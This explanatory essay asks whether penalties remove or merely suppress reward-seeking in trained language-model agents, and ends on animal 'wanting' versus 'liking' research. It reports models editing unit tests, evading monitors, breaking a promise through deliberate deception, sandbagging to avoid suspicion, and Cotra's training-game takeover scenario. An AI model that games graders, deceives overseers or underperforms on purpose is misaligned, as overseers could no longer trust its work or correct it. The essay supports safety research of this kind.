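# Why negative feedback may fail to extinguish reward-seeking in trained agents

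## Reward, penalty and what it means to extinguish a disposition

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use it to train systems that write software, browse the web and carry out other long tasks. They can also use it to make an unwanted behaviour rarer by giving that behaviour a low score. Negative feedback is any training signal meant to do this. Whether it removes the tendency behind the behaviour or only stops the tendency from showing is an open question in AI safety and a much older one in the psychology of animal learning.

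A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs by itself. Its trainers give it a programming problem and run tests on the code it submits. If that code can overwrite the tests, the agent can pass without solving the problem. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes an environment in which a small open model, Qwen3-4B, learns to do this. Suppose trainers add a monitor, a second program that inspects each submission for signs of cheating, and subtract reward whenever it finds any. Suppose also that after further training the cheating stops wherever anybody checks.

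Any of four changes inside the agent would produce the same clean record. The agent may have lost the trick, or it may still have it and use it only where a monitor is unlikely to run. It may cheat as often as before in a form that the monitor misses; models in the same study learned to evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Or it may have been choosing its actions all along by what it expected to score well, and now expects cheating to score badly.

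Such cheating also occurs in the training of working products. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes agents that were supposed to repair bugs in code repositories but instead obtained the published fix from leftovers in the environment or over the network. The developers cleaned up the environments, restricted access, and had a "hack agent" search for remaining leaks until it found none. This is a sensible way to remove the opportunity to cheat, but it doesn't establish what the agent would do if the opportunity returned.

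### How a reward changes a policy

A model's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a neural network. An *action* might be an arm movement for a household robot. For a language model, it is the next fragment of text, which may be part of an answer or of a command that a computer then runs.

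An *episode* is one complete attempt. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives a play of a game and a trip through a maze as examples. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which suits language models better. By that definition, an agent that does a job and then earns a separate score for confessing to its shortcuts has gone through two episodes, even if both are in a single transcript.

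The *reward* is a number that the *grader* assigns. The grader may be a test suite, a person, a monitor, or a reward model (a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer). *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

The training program then performs the *update*. For every weight, it calculates the small change that would have made the episode's actions more probable and multiplies that change by the score, so a negative score moves the weight in the opposite direction. After many thousands of episodes, actions that tended to come before high scores have become common and others rare.

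This procedure doesn't require the agent to know about the reward, which is a number sent to the program that adjusts the weights. Usually, a language model has finished its answer before the grader scores it, and the score never appears in the text the model reads. Reward in this sense is more like a breeder's choice of which dogs to mate than a biscuit given to a dog. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal representation of reward. But a model can also acquire such a representation. Language models have learned from a lot of text about how developers train language models, and an agent that can work out what the grader checks has a strategy that earns reward in many different environments.

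### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is the behaviour of getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of cheating on programming tasks, warns that a program which passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is not necessarily a hack, because it may just have a bug. The study's monitor looked for the unintended route itself, such as values copied from the visible tests into the solution, or a function that returns a fixed answer whatever its input.

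Reward-seeking is a disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A reward-seeking agent chooses its actions based on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. The same model might closely follow what it believes the grader rewards on coding tasks that resemble its training, but follow ordinary conversational habits in chat.

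Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, but the agent need not have had any notion of a score. Redwood Research likewise classifies rote tricks, such as hardcoding an answer, as reward hacking and distinguishes them from the pursuit of reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker will do honest work if its grader happens to reward what the designers want, and it will then behave like a model that follows the designers' intentions. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training selects among motives, stresses that models that look alike in training can behave radically differently afterwards.

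A penalty on cheating acts directly on the cause if the cheating is a rote habit. If the agent cheats because it seeks reward, it learns from the same penalty how the grader treats cheating. It then stops because cheating is no longer rewarded, so the improved behaviour comes from the reward-seeking that the trainers wanted to remove.

Reward-seekers also differ in why they pursue reward. A terminal reward-seeker treats the grader's approval as an end in itself. An instrumental one pursues approval as a means to something else, such as keeping its trainers from modifying it. Ordinary behaviour rarely reveals which kind a model is. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by the team behind the Højmark paper, proposes a test. Any reward-seeker should change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change. An instrumental one should also respond to changes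 in its beliefs about whether the grader has any power over its long-term goals. The team suspects that reward-seeking in current models is mostly terminal, but concedes that its measurements fit both readings.

### Three kinds of negative feedback

The mildest kind of negative feedback is to withhold reward. One way to do this is through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers by raising the probability of each successive fragment of text in them. A trainer can have the model answer many times, keep the answers that score well and fine-tune on those alone. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, lists this procedure as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The trainer discards the cheating answers, so no update directly lowers their probability. It falls only because the kept answers become more likely and probabilities must add up to one.

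A penalty is a negative score attached to the behaviour itself. How hard it pushes depends on the method, and one popular method has a peculiarity here. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same prompt several times and scores each answer against the others in its group. The number that multiplies the update, the advantage, is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the answer's own reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation.

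This formula can be applied to an experiment that He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They first built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. These models cheated on multiple-choice questions by picking a wrong option when the prompt hinted at it, for example by remarking that a senior researcher had named it as the answer. The researchers then tried to train the habit away. In the GRPO version, the model answered each question four times and received +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each answer that matched the hint.

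If one of the four answers is right and earns 1, and the other three are cheats that earn −1 each, the average reward is −0.5. The advantages are then about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each cheat. If each cheat earns 0 instead of −1, the advantages are exactly the same. With only two possible scores, GRPO therefore assigns the same advantages whether cheats are punished or just not rewarded.

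A penalty and a zero reward have different effects again when there is a third possible outcome. Take a coding group with one success, one honest failure and two cheats. If everything except success earns 0, the honest failure and the cheats all get a normalized advantage of −0.58. If cheats earn −1 instead, the honest failure rises to about +0.30 and the cheats fall to −0.90. Much of the penalty's effect is therefore to keep honest failure from being discouraged along with cheating.

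A penalty has no effect if all four answers in a group are cheats, because all four earn −1, none is above or below average, and the rewards don't push the model in any direction. He and colleagues mention a short round of SFT beforehand as one way to ensure that some answers in the group are good. It mattered for one of their two models, Qwen3-4B. Plain GRPO left that model's cheating rate at 74.8%, slightly above the initial 71.9%, while one pass of SFT followed by GRPO brought it down to 1.3%. Uniform groups can hardly be the whole reason plain GRPO failed, since it also roughly halved the model's accuracy on questions without hints, which takes updates of some kind.

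The third kind of negative feedback marks one answer as worse than another. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, without a separate reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this sort of comparison as negative feedback because it shows a model which answers to avoid, which imitating good answers does not. But a comparison only ranks the two answers, so the rejected one gets the same label whether it was a flagrant cheat or decent work that had a better rival.

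### What the agent has learned and what it does

A rat that has eaten its fill may ignore a lever it would press if it were hungry. Its behaviour has changed, but it still has what it learned about the lever. Psychologists call this the difference between learning and performance, and the distinction also applies to trained models. A model's performance is what it does in the situations sampled. What it has learned includes the rest of its policy, meaning the probabilities it would give to actions in untested situations. It also includes how close the model's weights are to weights that would produce other policies. Two models could act alike in every situation and still differ in how much further training it would take to make them cheat.

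Negative feedback can succeed to different degrees. The lowest standard is that the behaviour stops in training. A higher one is that it stops in all situations. The highest is that, if circumstances later favour the behaviour again, the agent relearns it no faster than it would have learned it from scratch. Only meeting the highest standard counts as removal, and anything less is suppression. All three standards apply to the evidence below, from both animals and language models.

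Trainers can often meet the lowest standard. In the monitor study, better-designed monitors cut reward hacking from between 70% and 100% to 0% in two environments, where the hacks were flattery in medical chat and made-up material in biographies. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the cheating rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without the hint but answers with the planted wrong answer when the hint is present. For their larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, SFT cut the rate from 70.3% to 5.9%, and plain GRPO cut it to 6.6%. These figures come from questions that the model had not seen in training, but both the questions and the hints were of the same type as in training.

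Even at this level, a low count of bad behaviour can mislead. He and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which trains the model directly against recorded examples of cheating. It cut Qwen3-4B's cheating rate to 0.6%, the lowest figure for that model. But the model then answered just 0.7% of questions with a hint correctly, far worse than random guessing. On questions without a hint, its accuracy fell from 46.8% before this training to 39.5%, so the damage was mostly on the questions where it used to cheat.

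A single situation in which the behaviour persists shows that an agent fails the middle standard, but no number of tests in which it is absent can establish that the agent meets it, because the untested situations may be the ones that matter. For a reward-seeker, those are fairly clearly the situations in which the agent expects nobody to check, or expects a grader with different preferences.

The highest standard is easier to test experimentally, since it requires comparing how quickly models learn to cheat. He and colleagues take a first step by measuring durability separately from immediate suppression. They train each treated model further, either on the data that first taught it to cheat or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and measure how much of the cheating returns. A quick return does not prove that any of the original disposition survived, though, because a capable model may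 learn an easy shortcut quickly whether or not it has used it before. The comparison also needs an otherwise identical model that never learned to cheat and goes through the same retraining.

Such a twin also cheats some of the time. Before being taught to cheat, GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint to the planted answer in 26.1% of cases, and Qwen3-4B in 19.8%. SFT therefore left GPT-OSS-20B cheating less than the original model had. That is a real improvement in behavior, but the habit could still be much easier to bring out than it is in the twin.

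## How training can produce an agent that seeks reward

He and colleagues knew what their models had learned because they had chosen what to teach them, but in ordinary training nobody knows this. A model that scores well on thousands of coding tasks may be trying to write code that works, trying to pass the tests, or just applying a large stock of useful habits, and its score would be the same in each case.

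In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it earned reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran straight past it. Højmark and colleagues mention a similar case from medicine, in which a program seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them.

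During the coin agent's training, "go to the coin" and "go right" produced the same moves and therefore the same rewards, so the updates could not favour one aim over the other. Something other than reward must have determined which aim the agent learned, perhaps that a network learns a direction more easily than the look of a coin. "Do whatever earns reward" would have fitted the training equally well, but an agent that has seen only one game could hardly form that aim. A language model might, because it has been trained on text about graders and rewards, though whether it will is disputed.

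### Reward as something that shapes the agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained agents generally will not make reward their main goal. He calls an agent with that goal a reward optimizer, meaning that it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In his example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognizing trash or steering the arm.

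Suppose the robot then finds out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened any thoughts about buttons. Because it cares about trash, it also has a reason not to press the button. Doing so would reinforce button-pressing and turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away.

Turner also rejects the inference that an agent must want high reward because training selects for getting high reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but that didn't make people pursue genetic fitness as their goal. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects as strongly for reaching red things as it does for getting high reward.

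Turner is right that an agent need never observe its reward unless its designers display it, so being trained by reward does not by definition make an agent want reward. Some agents could still come to want it, and Turner allows for this. He thinks that some people care about reward for its own sake and that trained agents may do so in a secondary way.

The red-object argument also gets weaker as training gets broader. An agent that writes sonnets, repairs code and plays chess won't find a coin or a trash can in all three tasks, but it will be graded on all three. Turner acknowledges in the essay that many different tasks might all strengthen thinking about reward, while each task strengthens its own specialized habits only in that kind of task.

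He also argued in 2022 that early in training an agent has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen, and that by the time it understands its training, other aims are already in place. In 2025 he conceded that this does not hold for language models, which know the concept of reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer. He cites as evidence an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model that could rewrite its own reward function almost never did.

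### One aim that fits every task

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Ajeya Cotra, 2022) reaches a more worrying conclusion. In its hypothetical scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a huge variety of tasks, with human feedback as a main source of reward. Cotra assumes that this method is enough to produce a system that can advance science by itself, that Magma moves as fast as it can, and that it takes only obvious precautions against a takeover. She does not consider all of these assumptions likely, but uses them to show what would happen without special efforts to prevent a takeover.

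In Cotra's scenario, Alex becomes a good planner and learns a great deal about its own situation, including the psychology of the people who score it. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays. The people who score Alex make systematic mistakes, such as rewarding false answers that they believe are true. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to appear honest and helpful at all times and to deceive people when doing so raises its score. Cotra calls this playing the training game.

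Suppose a grader mistakenly rewards the wrong answer on 2 of every 100 tasks. An agent that always does what its designers want earns reward on 98 of them, while one that always does what the grader rewards earns it on all 100. Turner's point about red objects doesn't apply here, because the two policies earn different amounts of reward.

But an agent can collect the extra reward without thinking about graders. If people like flattery on the two tasks, a habit of flattering them there earns the same reward. Updates also strengthen only what the agent already does some of the time, so they can't reinforce a deceptive answer that it never tries. Cotra has shown that Alex would have an incentive to play the training game. She then concludes that Alex will play it, because training pushes it to maximize expected reward. Turner disputes this step. Cotra answers such doubts by saying that anyone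 who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which training falls short of the best-scoring policy. That's a fair challenge, but predicting that training will get that close to the best-scoring policy is also a strong claim.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether models might fake good behaviour in training to gain power. Højmark and colleagues cite it, among other works, for the point that keeping track of the grader reliably earns high reward under almost any reward function, even when the grading has no errors. A single aim, combined with knowledge of how grading works, could replace many separate habits. Redwood Research makes a similar case for a wider family of motives it calls fitness-seeking, which includes wanting to be deployed regardless of reward.

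This argument doesn't single out reward, because "do what the user wants" is about as general an aim. That aim also applies to sonnets, code and chess, and it earns the same reward as long as the graders are accurate. Broad training may explain why an agent acquires some general aim, but explaining why that aim would be reward requires something like the grading errors Cotra describes.

The two sides mostly agree on how the updates work but disagree about what a large network will learn from them. An experiment could help resolve this by changing what an agent believes about its grader without rewarding it for anything. The agent's behaviour should change along with its belief if it acts on its idea of what the grader wants, and should persist if past rewards have only built up habits.

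Such a change still wouldn't make the agent a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In 2025 he proposed a stricter test. When the agent could either get a higher reward signal or complete the task, it would have to choose the signal more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal, for example by tampering with the reward function, and have learned both behaviors from ordinary reinforcement learning.

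### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, carried out the belief-changing experiment in 2026. The easiest way to give a model a belief about its grader is through the prompt. In one such test, a user asked for an odd number, and stray metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A model from a training run of OpenAI's o3 answered 4. But models often suspect that such prompts are tests. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

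The team therefore changed the models' beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of documents as if some false claim were true, and the model under study trains on them as it once trained on ordinary text. One claim was that OpenAI's automatic graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, to explicit loops. Another was that OpenAI's leadership insists on double quotation marks, and the documents for this claim included a transcript of a staff meeting where the rule was announced. The documents covered only what graders and other parties prefer. They never showed an AI model complying, because the model under study could then have simply imitated that behavior.

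The effect of planting a single belief in a model proved hard to interpret. Researchers trained a model organism to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents in which European law favoured list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, so it used list comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns of a grader's preference might follow it for the user's sake, assuming that users want the same thing.

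To rule this out, the team set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

grader gap = rate(grader wants f, rival wants not-f) − rate(grader wants not-f, rival wants f)

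where f is a feature of the code, such as list comprehensions, and each rate is the share of that copy's answers that have the feature. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is then 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, but so would one that cared about both equally.

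For most comparisons, the team replaces each rate p with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. In the example, the gap becomes about 2.2. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 99% is an increase of 1.65, while a rise from 50% to 54% is an increase of only 0.16.

To check the measure, the team applied it to three model organisms built from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right authority for all three. On list comprehensions, for example, the grader-pleasing model favored the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly toward the grader. The team attributes this to the model itself, because the original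 gpt-oss-120b leaned further toward the grader and the extra training did move it toward users. If that is right, comparing the gaps of related models is more informative than checking whether any one gap is above or below zero.

### The grader gap during a training run of o3

The team then measured four checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) from early to late in an o3 training run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the model that OpenAI released. The team trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. The team ran these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks and looked only at the style of the code.

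On average over the 14 sets, the late checkpoint sided with the grader against each of the three rivals more than the early one did, with an estimated probability that rounds to 1 in each case. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, although one of them, users against European law, probably shifted too (probability 0.98). The increase was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of agentic programming exercises, the probability that the gap had grown was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the rival. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

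Later checkpoints might make better use of the documents. All the checkpoints recalled the planted facts about equally well when asked directly, but the late one brought them up more often in its reasoning. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. However, the early checkpoint rarely mentioned the documents, so this check includes very little data from it. The late checkpoint may also favour the grader partly because graders have more to do with code than users or executives do. A conflict between the grader and the official Python style guide may be the best control for this, but the team hasn't tried it yet.

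Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one test, the agent needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the agent had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

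| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. In one promise-test transcript that the team admits it cherry-picked, the late checkpoint writes that the unit tests will fail if it keeps its word. It describes its plan as "explicit deception" and carries it out.

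The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior more. It then kept its promise in nine runs out of ten, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Its good conduct depended on that belief, and the team suspects this dependence could make reward-seeking hard to train away.

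These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward only builds habits, because the team changed the model's behaviour without giving it any reward. They fit Cotra's expectation that a model will learn to act on its knowledge of the grader, and do so more as training continues. However, they come from a single training run and mostly short tasks.

They also leave the model's motive open. A desire just to finish its tasks doesn't explain o3's 9%, since finishing the task required breaking the promise. But the experiment can't rule out that the model wants to do its tasks well and treats the grader's preferences as the definition of "well". It also can't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, since both kinds of model would respond to the new belief. These tests don't refute Turner's stricter prediction either, because none of them gave the model a chance to tamper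 with its reward.

### The grader gap in models that learned to cheat

If training that rewards cheating also makes a model care more about its grader, the grader gap should be large in models that have learned to cheat. Redwood Research supplied two such models, based on gpt-oss-120b and on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Both had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the unit tests. On list comprehensions, averaged over the three rivals, the gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

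The documents were all about OpenAI, so they may have been less relevant to a model from another company. But Redwood already had the impression that its gpt-oss-120b model learned to seek reward faster than the Kimi model and reasoned about it more openly, so the measure may reflect a real difference. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a rote trick would not explain why these models also changed their coding style to suit the grader.

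Document training can have side effects, and the team's own checks found signs of them. Before this training, the three model organisms sided with the authority they had learned to please in 67% to 72% of cases. Afterwards they did so in only 37% to 46%, although that authority was still their clear favourite. After document training, the gpt-oss-120b cheater edited the test file in just 2% of runs, no more often than the original model did. It still cheated by other means. One test was impossible to pass honestly, and the cheater passed it in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the original model.

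The team didn't compare its models before and after document training on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so the training may have changed them in other ways that nobody has noticed. This is a bigger problem for individual figures than for the trend during the o3 run, because every checkpoint went through the same procedure. The trend would still be affected if later checkpoints react differently to that procedure.

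### What system cards report

Developers publish system cards, which report on a new model's abilities and risks. Several from 2026 describe models that take their graders into account, and Højmark and colleagues summarize three from Anthropic. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". According to the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, early training snapshots speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their work to suit.

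Models don't always put such reasoning into words. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also monitored the network's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. This awareness doesn't necessarily mean that a model is seeking reward, because it can notice that it will be graded without changing its behavior.

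In the June card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also tested whether the awareness affects behaviour. It found that the model's internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from those that were not, and that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Suppressing the internal pattern associated with the grader while the model worked changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned. Most of the changes were superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic and presentational habits that graders encourage. Suppression did not lead to any egregious increase in misaligned behaviour, and the pattern was less active in deployment than in the training environments where it had been strong.

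## Wanting without liking in animals

Penalties seem to rest on the idea that an agent will stop pursuing an outcome if the outcome becomes bad enough. For animals, this would follow if they pursued things because they enjoyed them. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists who studied reward thought that they did, and that dopamine, a chemical some neurons use to signal to others, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs.

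The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson came to think that pleasure and pursuit depend on separate brain systems. They call the pleasure a reward gives *liking*. *Wanting*, or incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it, such as the smell of food. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, puts both words in quotation marks because neither process has to involve a conscious feeling. In this sense, a smoker can want a cigarette while wishing to quit.

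### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

A rat's facial reactions to taste give some evidence of what it likes. Human infants lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. Researchers infuse a solution into a rat's mouth through a thin tube and count its reactions on slow-motion video. They treat tongue protrusions and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes and headshakes as signs of disgust. The rat doesn't have to do anything to receive the solution, so researchers can measure its reaction to the taste separately from its effort to get it.

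Berridge's group was surprised when drugs that block dopamine receptors didn't weaken the liking reactions to sweetness, as Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Destroying the dopamine neurons' connections with a toxin didn't weaken the reactions either. Some rats lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two deep brain regions central to motivation and movement. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still showed normal liking reactions when a sweet solution reached their mouths.

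The rats could also still learn to dislike a taste. After taste-aversion training, they gaped at a sweet solution they had previously liked. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine is responsible for a reward's motivational value, not for its pleasure or for learning to predict it.

Other experiments raised wanting instead of removing it. *"Wanting," "Liking," and Their Relation to Consciousness* (Anselme and Robinson, 2015) describes mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels. In a runway test, these mice pursued sugar more than normal mice did, but their faces showed no more liking for it. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in appetite, made rats eat more even though it also made them respond to tastes with more expressions of disgust.

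Facial reactions show only the immediate response to a taste, which may be a small part of what makes a meal enjoyable, and they can't be used to test liking for an injected drug. Human ratings partly make up for these limits. Terry Robinson and Berridge cite studies of patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine. The patients gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about these and other rewards.

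### Incentive-sensitization theory

Many people relapse months or years after detoxification, when they no longer feel any withdrawal. Some drugs, such as nicotine, are highly addictive without being strongly pleasurable. These cases did not fit older theories, which held that people take drugs at first for pleasure and later to escape withdrawal. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed incentive-sensitization theory in 1993 to explain them.

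The theory starts from the finding that repeated, intermittent use of a drug can sensitize the dopamine system, so that the same dose releases more dopamine than it did at first. This happens only in some individuals, depending on their genes, past stress and other factors, and it lasts for months or years after the last dose. If dopamine produces wanting and not liking, these individuals will be increasingly drawn to the drug and its cues, even if they enjoy the drug no more than before, or less. The wanting focuses on drugs because the brain has learned to associate particular sights, places and rituals with them.

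Sensitization isn't always visible. In rats that have taken cocaine for six or more hours a day, tolerance and withdrawal can hide it for days or weeks, but it appears in tests a month after the drug stops. Surroundings also affect whether it shows. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, presumably because they know they can't smoke on a plane, but they start to crave cigarettes as landing approaches. Ten hours without craving is therefore little evidence that they are no longer addicted.

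The theory is about people who feel intense urges to take drugs despite dire consequences and a sincere wish to quit. It doesn't try to explain all drug use. Terry Robinson and Berridge report that only 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many people who abuse drugs in their youth later stop on their own.

A 1992 study by Fischman and Foltin gives a striking human example of wanting without liking. Cocaine users could press one button for an intravenous dose of cocaine and another for salt water. At the lowest dose, 4 milligrams, the users reported feeling nothing, their heart rate and blood pressure showed no detectable change, and they said both buttons were worthless. They still pressed the cocaine button more often, while insisting they were trying the two equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they described as a placebo,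 but did not work for a real placebo.

The low dose must have affected the users' brains in some way, because they favoured the right button. They may have felt a faint pleasure that they did not notice or report. Even so, asking them what they enjoyed would not have revealed which button they would press.

### Adding the body's present state to learned value

In standard models of learning, a cue has a value V, an estimate of the reward that will follow it. V changes only through experience, rising a little when the reward is better than expected and falling a little when it is worse. If something disgusting has followed a cue fifty times, the cue's V is negative, and only better experiences can raise it.

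Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, keep this learned value but distinguish it from the pull that the cue exerts at a given moment. The pull also depends on κ (kappa), a positive number that represents the present state of the body and brain, such as hunger, intoxication or sensitization. For a single cue followed directly by its reward, the model takes one of two forms:

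pull = κ × V

pull = V + log κ

If the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and the pull equals V in both forms. A κ above 1 raises the pull of a cue for something good, and a κ below 1 lowers it. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt mainly affects cues for salt.

In the researchers' simulations, an animal learns about a sugar cue according to V = 1.3 × (1 − e^(−t/3)), where t is the number of learning steps. After ten steps, V is about 1.25. If the animal then gets very hungry and κ rises to 4, the first formula gives a pull of 5.0. If it instead eats its fill and κ drops to 0.2, the pull is 0.25. The animal has learned nothing new about the cue in either case, so V is still 1.25, and the pull will return to 1.25 when κ returns to 1.

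Multiplying by κ can't make a repulsive cue attractive. If a salt cue has a V of −1.25 and κ is 5, the first formula gives about −6.3, which makes the cue more repulsive. The second formula, with natural logarithms, gives −1.25 + 1.61 = 0.36, so the cue now attracts the animal, again with no change in V. With a κ of 2, the result would be −0.56, and the cue would still repel the animal.

A negative multiplier would also change the sign, but it would reverse the animal's preferences. Suppose three drinks have values of 3, 2 and 1 before an illness makes all of them unpleasant. Multiplying these values by −1 makes the favourite the worst of the three. Subtracting 4 from each gives −1, −2 and −3, so the favourite is still the least bad, which is closer to what researchers observe.

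The model has no rule for calculating κ from the state of the body. The researchers choose its size, and they choose between the two formulas according to whether the cue's value has to change sign, so the model is better at describing changes in a cue's value than at predicting their size. It does predict that a cue's pull can change the first time the animal encounters the cue in a new state, before the animal has had any chance to revise V.

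Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction by recording from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region through which the brain's reward circuits send their output. Rats learned that one tone came before a sugar solution and another before an unpleasantly salty one, and only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly. The researchers then gave the rats injections that made them salt-deficient for the first time. The salt tone now made the neurons fire at least as strongly as the sugar tone did, although the rats had not tasted salt since the injections.

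A second experiment gave rats two cues in a row, followed by sugar. In the full model, κ acts on the reward immediately ahead and leaves more distant rewards unchanged, so it should affect the second cue most. Amphetamine increased the neurons' response mainly to that cue, and so did sensitization from earlier binges on the drug. The second cue also drew the rats most strongly to the sugar dish.

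### The salt lever

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a cue that rats could approach, because neurons that fire at a tone don't prove that the rat is attracted to it. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a pulse of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater entered the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

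After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers gave the 12 rats injections that mimic the hormonal signals of salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not just made them more active.

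Several days later, when the rats' salt levels were normal, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test. They had continued to associate the lever with salt throughout, but the state of their bodies determined whether the lever attracted or repelled them.

The experiment shows that a cue can stop being repulsive despite a long record of bad outcomes, even before the animal has had a good one. It doesn't show wanting without liking, because salt deficiency also made the taste pleasant. When the researchers infused the solution later on the test day, the rats mostly showed liking, and more than 80% had already made some liking expressions in response to the lever alone.

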